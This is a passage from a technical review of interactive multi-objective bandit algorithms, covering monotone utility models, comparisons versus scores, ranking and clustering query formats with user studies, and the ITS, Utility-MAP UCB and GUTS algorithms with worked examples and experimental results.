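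Zintgraf and colleagues argue that the linear mean is a rule of thumb that can mislead the later search, whereas the virtual comparisons only enforce something true. That fits the result and the arithmetic above. The number five is less well supported, because they had no principled rule for when to drop the linear mean and left one to future work. A noisier user or a different number of objectives might call for a later switch. The simulated utilities were also all sums of separate curves, so no user in the experiment resembled the decision maker in the five-arm problem, for whom a zero on one objective cancels the value of the other. A linear starting point probably suits users with additive utilities better than users like that decision maker.

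### Models that are monotone by design

More recent work tries to build monotonicity into the model. Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks, trained on the same answers from different random starting points. They make every connection weight positive by passing it through an exponential function, so that raising an input raises the output. This does not quite guarantee monotonicity, because their activation function, Swish, dips slightly for negative inputs. Training penalizes a network whenever it fails to score the preferred vector above the other by a clear margin. They use the disagreement among the eight networks to measure uncertainty, in place of the spread of a posterior.

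Utility has no fixed unit, so two networks can rank everything identically while one produces outputs a hundred times larger. The researchers therefore rescale each network before combining them. They had also tried a fully Bayesian neural network, trained by a method that works well on numerical data, but it struggled with comparisons because utility has no fixed unit.

They tested the ensemble on six simulated design problems, with twenty runs each and some noise in the users' answers. Regret was the gap between the best possible utility and that of the best design tried so far. The ensemble did better than the Gaussian process and every other method that had to learn the utility, except that a linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. The ensemble did worse without the positive weights, which is direct evidence that monotonicity helps. It still beat the Gaussian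 process, so monotonicity accounts for only part of its lead. Wang and colleagues report that the Gaussian process predicted users' choices fairly accurately, and that its main weakness was its uncertainty estimates. They had also limited questions to results already observed, which hurt the Gaussian process, but it still did worse than the ensemble when they removed the limit.

Moss, Astfalck and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything*, return to the Gaussian process and remove the obstacle that Roijers and colleagues met. Their method, FlowGP, draws functions from the Gaussian process without writing down the posterior. It starts from random noise and transforms it into a function in small steps. At each step, it samples several functions that the current state could still become, checks how well each satisfies the required condition, and nudges the draw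 towards those that do. The condition can be almost anything for which a program can calculate a likelihood and its slope, and monotonicity is one of their examples.

Probit answers also meet that requirement, so in principle a single draw can both reflect her answers and be monotonic, and Thompson sampling needs only one draw per round. Moss and colleagues warn that the quality of the draws may suffer if the condition is very improbable under the prior. With a zero mean and a small φ, most functions wiggle and few rise steadily in every objective, so the warning applies here unless φ is well chosen.

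In this literature, monotonicity can also describe how a model's scores change after an answer. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, call a model monotone if preferring a to b always raises the score of a and lowers that of b. They point out that many widely used models lack this property, and that until their work the only models proven to have it could not generalize to options nobody had compared. They identify conditions under which a class of generalizing models is monotone. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) proves a weaker property for a broad class of models, including Bradley–Terry, namely that giving a little weight to a new clear-cut answer raises the preferred option's score relative to the other's.

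The Bayesian logistic regression described earlier has the weaker property but lacks the stronger one. Suppose the decision maker prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1). With equal prior variances, the estimated weights move along the difference vector, (−0.5, 0.3). For each unit of movement, the score of (0.9, 0.1) falls by 0.42, but the score of the balanced arm she preferred, (0.4, 0.4), also falls, by 0.08, while the score of the opposite extreme, (0.1, 0.9), rises by 0.22.

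## Pairs, rankings and groups as questions

The models above all learn from comparisons, though the decision maker could instead score each value vector out of 100. Zintgraf and colleagues chose comparisons because they consider it unnatural to express how much one likes something as a number, and because scores drift with mood. They add that comparative answers are typically more consistent over time. A comparison does seem less informative than a score, since it has only two possible values and a score can take a hundred.

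### The evidence that people compare better than they score

They cite Kingsley's *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (2006) for the point about consistency, but it cannot support the claim because nobody in the experiment gave a score. The 327 students each made 155 choices between two goods, such as a restaurant meal and a campus music festival, or between a good and a sum of money.

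The data do show how stable comparisons are. After the 155 choices, the computer repeated some of them without telling the students. The students reversed 8.9% of the repeated answers that had been consistent with their other choices and 61% of those that had not. Inconsistent answers were rare, so the students reversed about one in eight repeated answers overall. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the average error rate was roughly 7%, not far from the 5% that Reymond and colleagues assume.

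Students' choices also became less noisy with practice. Kingsley fitted an error with a standard deviation of 296 + 340/j dollars at the jth choice, which falls from $636 at the first choice to $330 at the tenth and changes little after that. Much of the remaining error probably reflects real differences between students, because the model gives them all the same underlying values. *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments* (Kingsley and Brown, 2010) also reports that people get better at telling goods apart as they make more choices. The models in the previous section assume constant noise, so they probably give too much weight to a decision maker's first few answers.

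Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested comparisons against scores. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. They assigned each worker at random either to compare items or to give each item a number. They converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two successive items had received the higher number.

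| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
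| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in six of the seven, though several of the gaps are small. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the "errors" in those tasks are disagreements between workers. These two tasks come closest to stating a preference, and comparing led to less disagreement in one and more in the other. Workers may also disagree because their tastes differ, and that kind of disagreement doesn't measure how reliably one person answers questions about her own trade-offs.

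Comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give worse estimates, because each score carries more detail. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) concludes that comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough. Shah and colleagues checked this on three tasks, using the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons estimated the true values much better for distances and somewhat better for piano notes, while the two methods did equally well for spelling mistakes. Comparisons also ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks, and order matters more than exact values for choosing an arm.

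*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found stronger statistical evidence that direct comparisons differ from scores converted to comparisons in more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines. The paper measured this evidence with p-values, which also depend on sample size, and a difference does not show which answers are closer to what people want.

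Recent work is less dismissive of scores. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but a thumbs-up may mean different things to different people. With a single decision maker, the only such problem is drift in her own standards. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, so both kinds of answer fit one model, and identifies a simple setting in which combining the two works better than using either alone on the same budget. The claim that ratings are easier need not contradict the times in the table, since giving a thumbs-up takes less thought than estimating a frequency.

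### Four ways to ask about seven items

A learner can ask for comparisons in different ways. Zintgraf and colleagues studied four formats. Each starts with two value vectors and introduces one new vector with each later question.

In the pairwise format, the decision maker compares the item she preferred in the last question with a new item. In the full ranking format, she inserts the new item into an ordered list. In the clustering format, she picks a best item and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad. In the top-rank format, she puts the best few in order and leaves the rest in one group. She may rearrange earlier items in every format except the pairwise one.

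The table shows what each format yields for seven items, with clusters of two and four and a top three. The last column shows how many of the 21 possible pairs her answers settle if she makes no errors.

| Format | Pairs the learner enters | Pairs the answers settle |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against newcomer | 6 | 6 to 21 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 21 |
| Best item and two clusters | 10 | 14 |
| Top three in order, rest together | 6 | 15 |

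Of the ten pairs in the clustering row, two compare the best item with each of the two good ones, and eight compare each good item with each of the four bad ones. These pairs already imply that the best item beats the four bad ones, so the row doesn't list those comparisons separately.

How much the pairwise format reveals depends on the order in which the items arrive, which is a matter of chance. If her favourite is in the first pair, it wins every comparison, and she never reveals how she orders the other six. If the items arrive from worst to best, each new item wins, and her six answers give the complete order. When the order is random, her answers settle about nine of the 21 pairs on average.

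A ranking question gives the learner more information than a pairwise question, partly because the decision maker does more work to answer it. She may need three mental comparisons to find the right place in a list of six, and up to 14 to build the whole list.

### What a ranking loses when the learner splits it into pairs

The Gaussian-process model described earlier accepts only pairs, so the learner has to split up a ranking before using it. Zintgraf and colleagues enter a ranking from a down to g as a over b, b over c and so on, as if the decision maker had answered six separate questions. The error model assumes that the decision maker forms a new impression of both items for each question. But someone who ranks seven items together probably forms a single impression of each, so if she overrates b, the same mistake makes a less likely to beat b and b more likely to beat c.

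One measure of the distortion is how strongly a ranking can count as evidence against indifference. If she liked all seven items equally, each of the 5,040 possible orders would be equally likely. If her utilities were so far apart that she never erred, the order she gave would be certain. A ranking can therefore favour clear preferences over indifference by a factor of up to 5,040, while six separate answers, each with a probability of one half under indifference, can do so by at most 2⁶ = 64.

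Entering all 21 pairs would not fix this, because it would count the same seven impressions repeatedly and raise the factor to 2²¹, or about two million. The clustering format has a milder version of the same problem. Its ten pairs give a factor of 1,024, although there are only 105 ways to pick a best item and then a cluster of two. Splitting answers into pairs therefore understates the information in a ranking and overstates the information in a grouping.

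A chain of neighbours is also a poor design for estimating utilities. Shah and colleagues showed how accurately n separate comparisons can determine the utilities of d items, depending on which pairs are compared. If one item is compared with all the others, or every pair is compared equally often, the total squared error is of order d²/n. If only neighbours in a line are compared, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n. Intuitively, this is because the estimated gap between the two ends adds up the errors of all the steps in between.

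The damage is probably smaller in practice, because a Gaussian process also links similar items, and a learner looking for the best arm needs accuracy mainly at the top of the list. Zintgraf and colleagues also keep earlier, shorter lists in the data. If a new item is ranked between a and b, the data still include the old pair, in which a beats b, as well as the two new pairs. A seven-item list can therefore contribute up to 11 different pairs.

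A likelihood designed for rankings avoids the splitting altogether. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, use for rankings inferred from another kind of feedback. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which she picks the best of all k items, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

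P(v₁ ≻ v₂ ≻ … ≻ v_k) = Πⱼ exp(u(vⱼ)/s) / [exp(u(vⱼ)/s) + … + exp(u(v_k)/s)]

For two items, this is the logistic model from the previous section, with the same scale s. For seven items of equal utility, it gives each ranking a probability of 1/7 · 1/6 · … · 1/1 = 1/5,040. A top-three ranking uses only the first three factors. In the earlier comparison from the five-arm problem, with s = 0.25, the decision maker has an 85% chance of preferring (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9). Adding (0.9, 0.1) lowers the chance that (0.4, 0.4) is ranked first to 74%, because the decision maker may mistakenly prefer either rival.

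The model assumes the same s for every choice and every list length, although a person may sort the bottom of a list carelessly. Shah and colleagues expect noise to grow with the number of items shown, and they cite advice from psychology to show no more than seven. Their theory does not identify the best number, because showing more items changes only the constant factors in the error.

### Simulated users favour rankings

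Zintgraf and colleagues first compared the formats on the five-objective simulated users described earlier. They ran each format 100 times at each noise level (σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1).

The pairwise format did worst. It improved more slowly than the others and levelled off at a lower utility. It fell furthest behind at the higher noise level. Full ranking was generally best, although at high noise its lead over the clustering and top-rank formats was not significant. The formats performed in much the same order with and without the added monotonicity information.

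Zintgraf and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the fitted utility function. Data showing only that six items lost to a winner give the learner little information about how those six compare, and so a poor basis for choosing which new item to show next. Their plots of individual runs support this, since the function fitted to rankings follows the true one more closely even where both formats have led to a nearly optimal item.

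The set-up also favours ranking in two ways. It measures progress per question, regardless of how much work a question takes. It also has the simulated user form a fresh, noisy impression of every item on the list at each ranking question, so by the time the list has seven items she has formed 2 + 3 + … + 7 = 27 impressions, compared with 12 for pairs. A real person who slots a new item into an existing list probably does not reconsider all the others. The extra impressions help most when each one is unreliable, which may be why pairs fell furthest behind at high noise. They matter little at σ = 0.01, so ranking's lead there is better evidence that the order itself helps.

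The clustering result is even less certain because the simulated user formed groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar values together. Zintgraf and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary, since nobody has established how people form such groups.

### Fifty workers choosing jobs

The same researchers then tested three of the formats on 50 Mechanical Turk workers. They left out top-rank because it mixes ranking and clustering. The items were 50 job offers with different salaries, probation lengths and numbers of days working from home. Each worker read a description of a fictional person's priorities, which expressed a known utility function in plain words, and answered on that person's behalf for one minute per format, with the formats in random order.

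All three formats reached similar utility. Workers answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions, so the per-question advantage seen in simulation disappeared, while rankings and groups still took longer to answer. The task may have been too easy to show a difference between the formats. With only three attributes and 50 offers, ten questions may be enough to find a good job with any of them.

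When the workers said which format they would want in a decision-making tool, they put ranking first most often and last least often. But they complained of too much effort slightly more often with ranking, and they felt most often that the algorithm understood them when it asked about pairs. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised Zintgraf and colleagues, who had expected it to be the easiest. They suggest that people like ranking because it gives them more control and keeps earlier items in view.

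Because the workers applied preferences given to them in a written description, the researchers knew the right answer and could measure success. But the workers did not have to discover what they wanted, as the students in Kingsley's data seem to have done to some extent as they went along. The study therefore could not detect whether a visible list helps people work out their own priorities.

### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

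The third test used real preferences. Amsterdam simulates traffic-light policies before applying them, and Zintgraf and colleagues simulated two hours of rush hour ten times for each of 256 settings in one of the city's busiest areas. The eleven objectives were delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the Pareto-dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the municipality searched these with each format until they were satisfied.

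| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | pairs | ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Time on pairs | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts needed about half as many questions with ranking as with pairwise comparisons, and both preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare. It is unclear which format is faster, because each expert spent more time overall on the one they used first. The first expert took about 13 seconds per ranking question and 11 per pairwise question, while the second took about 31 and 8.

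Both experts chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, so at least one of them ended up with a different traffic policy depending on the format. That is a good reason to take the choice of format seriously, but it does not show that ranking led to the better policy. Nobody knows the experts' true utilities, and if their priorities differed, as they may have, they had no reason to agree. Each expert also ranked at most about a dozen of the 75 settings, so their agreement may partly reflect which settings the algorithm showed them.

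Of the three tests, the simulation favors ranking most clearly, but it is also the least like a real person answering questions on a screen. The evidence from people suggests that many of them like ranking and that it needs fewer questions, but it doesn't show that ranking finds better options in the same time.

### User studies since 2025

Chen and colleagues compared pairs, full rankings and partial rankings with their own format, in which the user adjusts targets and strict limits for each objective. Their 21 Mechanical Turk workers chose computer-generated magazine covers, trading realism against vivid colour. These workers also followed a stated goal, such as high realism, instead of their own taste.

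On a five-point scale of mental effort, full ranking scored 2.25, pairs 2.75, partial ranking 3.00 and adjustable limits 3.75. The workers found full ranking the least tiring, whereas the job-offer study had found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. They also found it the least expressive, at 2.58 compared with 3.20 for pairs and 4.25 for adjustable limits. The significance tests only compared the new format with each of the others, so they do not establish a difference between rankings and pairs.

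The same researchers had one expert plan radiotherapy for three past cervical cancer patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes to find a plan. On a score where 1 roughly matches the plan that doctors had approved, full ranking reached 0.82, pairs and partial ranking both reached 0.80, and adjustable limits reached 1.11. One expert is weak evidence, but the similar scores for pairs and rankings agree with the job-offer study. The higher score for adjustable limits suggests that letting people say more than "better" or "worse" may matter more than how many items they order at once. However, the adjustable-limits method also chose which plans to show in its own way, which may explain part of its lead. Asking for an improvement in one particular objective is another way to say more than "better" or "worse".

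Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared asking people about groups of video clips with asking about pairs. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judged clips of a simulated hopping robot, following a written rule about which movement was better. They spent 21 minutes with each interface. The group interface let them browse the clips and choose what to compare, and they gave 86.7% more preferences with it. 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained on the group preferences did better on average, but the difference was not significant. Participants found the group interface more demanding.

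Simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues help explain where such gains come from. When an algorithm chose the groups, group questions produced about three times as many preferences as pairwise questions and somewhat better robots, though the improvement was not significant. When both formats supplied the same number of preferences, these groups did significantly worse than pairs, so their advantage had come from quantity. With equal numbers, groups that a simulated user chose to cover the whole range from bad to good still did slightly better than pairs, but not significantly.

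One person can answer only a limited number of comparisons. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied assistive robots for people with paralysis. Covering every pair of robot settings would have taken 153 comparisons, and the researchers imposed a 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue.

In these studies, a result stayed the same once a person had seen it, but in a bandit, the estimate for an arm changes with every pull. A pairwise question shows two current estimates only until it is answered, while a list that grows one item at a time keeps old estimates on the screen. The decision maker must then either place the new item among outdated estimates or sort the whole list again, which loses much of the saved effort that makes ranking attractive.

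## Learning about the options and the person at the same time

A decision maker's past answers remain evidence about her utility function even after new pulls change the estimated rewards. If she says that she prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.12, 0.85), she is judging those numbers, so her answer is still informative if later pulls change the second arm's estimate to (0.1, 0.9). An algorithm that learns about the arms and the person together can keep two separate records, one of the rewards from each arm and one of the vectors she has compared. This separation relies on her utility function not depending on the values of the available arms, an assumption that Roijers and colleagues state explicitly.

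### How each kind of learning helps the other

Reymond and colleagues describe a cycle in which a better estimate of the utility function narrows the search for the best arm, and the narrower search yields more relevant trade-offs to ask the decision maker about.

A learner that knows roughly what the decision maker wants can leave most arms poorly measured, which can save many pulls. In the 20-arm test problems described below, the noise has an average variance of 0.05, so estimating one arm's mean on one objective with a standard error of 0.02 takes 0.05 / 0.02² = 125 pulls. Measuring all 20 arms this precisely would take 2,500 pulls, while the researchers compared their algorithms after 1,500.

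Knowing the arms' values reduces the number of questions in much the same way. Twenty arms form 190 pairs, but if an arm's values on two objectives are unrelated, on average only 3.6 arms are undominated, and these form about six pairs. Because her utility is monotonic, none of the other arms can be her favourite, so she never has to judge them.

The cycle can also make an early mistake persist. If the learner misreads her first answers, it may pull her favourite arm too rarely, keep a poor estimate of it, and never include it in a question that would correct the error. Thompson sampling guards against this by acting on random draws from both posteriors, so arms and trade-offs that still have a reasonable chance of mattering keep coming up.

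In the framework that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 and used again in 2026, the learner does not have to ask the user separate questions. After every pull, it receives the reward vector and the user's utility as a number, so each pull provides evidence about both the arm and the person. In the algorithms below, a pull reveals only the reward vector, and the learner can learn about the decision maker only from her comparisons.

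### Two algorithms for linear utility

Two algorithms from 2017, Utility-MAP UCB and Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), learn linear utilities this way. Both estimate her weights by Bayesian logistic regression, but they deal with uncertainty differently.

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", an alternative to Thompson sampling in which the learner gives every arm a bonus for being uncertain and pulls the arm with the highest total. For a single objective with rewards between 0 and 1, the best-known version gives arm a the score

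µ̂ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

where µ̂ₐ is its average reward so far, nₐ the number of times the learner has pulled it, and t the total number of pulls. After 125 pulls, an arm with an average of 0.6 from 100 pulls scores 0.91, and one with an average of 0.4 from 25 pulls scores 1.02. The learner therefore pulls the apparently worse arm, because it knows less about it.

Utility-MAP UCB applies this idea to utility. It stores each arm's average reward vector and pull count, together with the user's comparisons. From the comparisons it computes the most probable weights (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), then uses them to turn each arm's average vector into one number before adding the bonus. Its questions also depend on these weights, so the prior is important. Using maximum likelihood instead led to the problem described earlier, in which an extreme early estimate ends the questions permanently.

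ITS replaces the single best guess with random draws. The original version assumes that each objective either succeeds or fails on every pull, so it can keep a Beta posterior for each arm and objective. In every round, it draws two complete sets of arm means and two weight vectors. It pairs the first set of means with the first weights and the second set with the second weights, and finds the best arm in each pairing. If the two pairings favour different arms, she compares the two winning vectors. The algorithm then pulls the winner of the first pairing.

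For example, take two ambulance plans, scored on punctuality and fuel saving:

| | Weights drawn | Plan A drawn | Plan B drawn | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.71, 0.40) | (0.55, 0.62) | 0.586 | 0.578 |
| Second pairing | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.66, 0.45) | (0.52, 0.58) | 0.545 | 0.553 |

The pairings yield different best plans, so ITS asks the director whether she prefers (0.71, 0.40) or (0.52, 0.58). It sends out the ambulances under plan A.

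This rule makes questions rarer as the learner becomes more certain. If p(a) is the posterior probability that arm a is her best, two independent draws disagree with probability

1 − Σₐ p(a)²

With two arms, the chance that ITS asks a question is 50% when each arm is equally likely to be better, 9.5% when one arm has a 95% chance of being better, and 2% when that chance is 99%. Uncertainty about her weights leads to a question only if it affects the choice of arm. If every plausible weight vector favours plan A, ITS stops asking, even if its estimate of how much she values fuel is still rough.

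In simulations, both algorithms had regret close to that of the corresponding bandit rule that was given the true weights from the start, and ITS did better than Utility-MAP UCB. One likely reason is that Utility-MAP UCB uses a single best guess at the weights and ignores how uncertain that guess is. Some of the difference may also come from the underlying bandit rules, since UCB and Thompson sampling can perform differently even with one objective.

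### Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling, step by step

Since ITS considers only linear utilities, it cannot represent a decision maker who wants balance. Roijers and colleagues designed Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) to remove this restriction. GUTS replaces the weights with the Gaussian process described earlier and adds safeguards against unnecessary questions. It starts with no rewards and no answers, and each round has six steps:

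1. Draw a plausible value vector for every arm from the posterior over the arms.
2. Remove each arm that another arm dominates in this draw.
3. Draw two utility functions from the Gaussian process, each only at the vectors that remain.
4. Find the best remaining arm under each utility function. Call them a₁ and a₂.
5. If a₁ and a₂ are different arms, their rewards differ significantly and the waiting period is over, ask the decision maker which of their two drawn vectors she prefers. Store her answer and restart the waiting period. Otherwise, shorten the waiting period by one pull.
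6. Pull a₁ and store the reward vector.

The order of the steps has a small drawback. GUTS chooses a₁ before asking the question and pulls it whatever the answer is. If she says she prefers a₂, her answer cannot affect which arm is pulled until the next round.

Step 5 has three conditions because the decision maker's time is limited. Requiring the utility functions to disagree keeps questions focused on arms that might be her best. The significance test prevents questions about differences that may be noise. The waiting period represents a person who is busy or slow to answer. With a waiting period of three, GUTS can ask her at most once every four pulls.

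The test is Hotelling's T², a version of Student's t-test for vectors. It uses all the rewards seen so far from both arms, and GUTS asks the question only if the p-value is at most 0.01. In the five-arm problem, where the noise on each objective has a variance of 0.005, the difference between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) typically becomes significant after about three pulls of each arm. The difference between the neighbours (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.8) takes about eight. If the variance were 0.05, as it is on average in the 20-arm problems, a difference of 0.1 on each objective would take about fifty pulls of each arm to become significant.

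The test measures whether the arms deliver different results, but the decision maker may find two arms equally good even when their results are far apart. GUTS also repeats the test over many rounds, so the chance of at least one false alarm during a long run is well above 1%. That matters little, because a false alarm leads to one premature question and does not commit the learner to an arm.

### One round with the five arms

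Suppose GUTS has pulled each of the five arms six times and has one answer from the decision maker, who preferred (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9). Her true utility is still 6.25·µ₁·µ₂. A round might begin with these draws:

| True value vector | Drawn vector | First utility draw | Second utility draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0.02, 0.79) | removed | removed |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.09, 0.91) | −0.6 | 0.1 |
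| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.41, 0.38) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.81, 0.01) | removed | removed |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The first utility function ranks (0.88, 0.12) highest and the second ranks (0.41, 0.38) highest. Six pulls of each arm are normally enough for a significant difference, so if the waiting period is over, GUTS presents her with these two vectors to choose between. She will probably choose the balanced one, which is worth 0.97 to her, while the other is worth 0.66. GUTS records her answer but still pulls the arm at (0.9, 0.1), which adds 0.4375 to the user regret.

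The next table shows how much such answers help. It gives the probability that GUTS pulls each undominated arm after zero, one and two answers. For simplicity, the learner already knows the arms' true values. The Gaussian process has the same settings as before (φ = 0.25 and σ = 0.3, with the Laplace approximation).

| Answers so far | Pulls (0.1, 0.9) | Pulls (0.4, 0.4) | Pulls (0.9, 0.1) | Utility draws disagree | Expected regret per pull |
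|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 26% | 37% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9) | 12% | 42% | 46% | 60% | 0.26 |
| Also prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) | 18% | 65% | 18% | 52% | 0.15 |

Two answers halve the expected regret. After the first, GUTS still pulls (0.9, 0.1) slightly more often than her favourite, although her favourite has the higher estimated utility. The utility of (0.9, 0.1) is less closely tied to that of the other arms, so it varies more independently from draw to draw and is the highest more often. For the same reason, GUTS is most likely to ask her to compare these two arms next, with a probability of 38% in any round where the other conditions hold. GUTS has no explicit rule for choosing the arm whose utility is most uncertain relative to her favourite's, but it asks about that arm because the draws differ on which of the two is better.

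### Why GUTS draws the arms only once

ITS draws the arm means twice per round, while GUTS draws them once. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, a 2018 workshop paper by Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, presented an earlier version of GUTS that drew them twice, as ITS does.

Comparing two complete draws can lead to useless queries. If the learner knows the utility function exactly but has pulled two arms only a few times, plan A may look better under one draw of the means and plan B under the next. The algorithm would then query the director, although it could learn nothing new from her answer. It would need more pulls to find out which plan is better. With a single set of means, both utility functions are applied to the same vectors, so they can disagree only because the learner is uncertain about the person.

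Sharing one draw θ of the arm means reduces the number of questions because it makes disagreement less likely. With a shared θ, the probability of disagreement is the average over θ of 1 − Σₐ p(a | θ)², where p(a | θ) is the probability that arm a is her best if θ is correct. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so this probability is at most 1 − Σₐ p(a)², the value for two complete draws, where p(a) is the average of p(a | θ) over θ. The learner still chooses which arm to pull from one complete draw, so given the same answers, sharing θ doesn't change how often it would pull each arm.

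A single draw also avoids another kind of pointless question, in which one of the two vectors dominates the other. With two sets of means, the winning vector from one set can dominate the winning vector from the other, and the workshop version needed an extra check to avoid asking about such pairs. This cannot happen in a single draw from which GUTS has already removed the dominated arms.

Roijers and colleagues tested both schemes on the five arms. Regret was the same, and GUTS needed fewer questions with a single draw, as the argument implies.

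### Results with five arms

In the five-arm problem, the regret of GUTS grew much more slowly than the number of pulls, while the regret of ITS did not level off in this way. Without a waiting period, GUTS performed nearly as well as a version of Thompson sampling that knew the true utility function from the start. Roijers and colleagues used this version, which has to learn about the arms but never has to ask the decision maker anything, as their benchmark throughout.

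ITS fails because no set of weights ranks (0.4, 0.4) first, as the arithmetic in the first section shows. Its questions probably made the result worse. The balanced arm hardly ever wins a draw under linear utilities, so it hardly ever appears in a question. The questions mostly compare (0.1, 0.9) with (0.9, 0.1), which are worth the same to her. Her answers are therefore close to random, and the estimated weights stay near one half, where the top-ranked arm keeps alternating between the two.

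The researchers' published code, *morl guts*, uses waiting periods of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pulls for the five-arm runs. Longer waiting periods led to fewer questions and somewhat more regret, but GUTS still found the right arm. Turning off the significance test had no significant effect on regret and slightly increased the number of questions. The test is of little use on this problem because the noise is so low that arms become distinguishable after a few pulls.

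A second experiment, inspired by organic farming, kept the five mean vectors but changed the rewards and the utility function. In it, a farmer wants to attract two species of insect that each eat a different pest. The utility is the smaller of the two average counts, min(µ₁, µ₂), so having many insects of one species cannot make up for a lack of the other. The counts follow Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean, so the balanced arm has a variance of 0.4 on each objective, eighty times as much as before.

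The learner handles counts by changing only the posterior over the arms. After n pulls with a total count of s on one objective, that posterior is a gamma distribution with mean (s + 0.5)/n. For example, four insects over ten field visits give a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so the arm's value is still quite uncertain. Over 30 trials, GUTS again had sub-linear regret at every waiting period. Even with no waiting period, it needed fewer questions than ITS.

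These two experiments show that GUTS can find a compromise arm that a weighted sum of the objectives misses. Both are hard for ITS because Roijers and colleagues chose utilities that it cannot represent. They do not show how much performance GUTS gives up when the decision maker's utility is linear, in which case ITS has far less to learn.

### Results with twenty random arms

The larger experiment used 30 randomly generated bandits, each with 20 arms and two objectives. Roijers and colleagues drew the arms' mean vectors from a normal distribution and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The noise on the two objectives could be positively or negatively correlated. Each simulated user had a random third-order polynomial utility function and made errors, with noise of about 2% of the best arm's utility.

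After 1,500 pulls with no waiting period, GUTS had only 5.8% more regret than the informed benchmark, which knew the utility function from the start. It is less clear how close either algorithm came to the best achievable performance, because neither has a proven regret bound here. GUTS is supported only by experiments. The usual guarantees for Thompson sampling with normal rewards do not cover the benchmark, because a nonlinear function of normally distributed means is not normally distributed.

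As the rules in step 5 would suggest, GUTS asked few questions at first, because the differences between arms were not yet significant, then asked many, and then asked fewer as its estimate of the utility function improved. With four and six objectives, regret was still sub-linear but further above the benchmark.

### The price of waiting

Roijers and colleagues also ran the 20-arm problems with waiting periods of 5, 10 and 20 pulls.

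| Waiting period | Extra regret over the benchmark at 500 pulls | Questions, compared with no waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 pulls | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 38.8% | 45.4% |

These percentages are for 500 pulls, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.8% above, which is for 1,500. Much of the loss from not knowing her preferences comes early, while the benchmark's own regret keeps growing, so the extra regret of any version is probably a larger percentage of the benchmark's regret at 500 pulls than at 1,500.

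The researchers conclude that regret rises less steeply than the number of questions falls. This is true of total regret, which rises by 17% when the waiting period goes from 5 to 20, while the number of questions falls by 42%. But most of that regret comes from learning about the arms, which the benchmark also has to do. The extra regret over the benchmark, which is the part that questions can reduce, more than doubles. Whether asking fewer questions is worth the extra regret depends on how undesirable a question is compared with a bad pull, and the experiment did not assign a value to either.

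Roijers and colleagues suggest that GUTS gains more from each question when it has to wait, because it learns more about the arms in the meantime. A simpler explanation may be that successive questions tend to repeat each other, so the learner can skip many of them without losing much, however accurate its arm estimates are. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by giving the learner accurate arm values from the start and checking whether spreading the questions out still helps.

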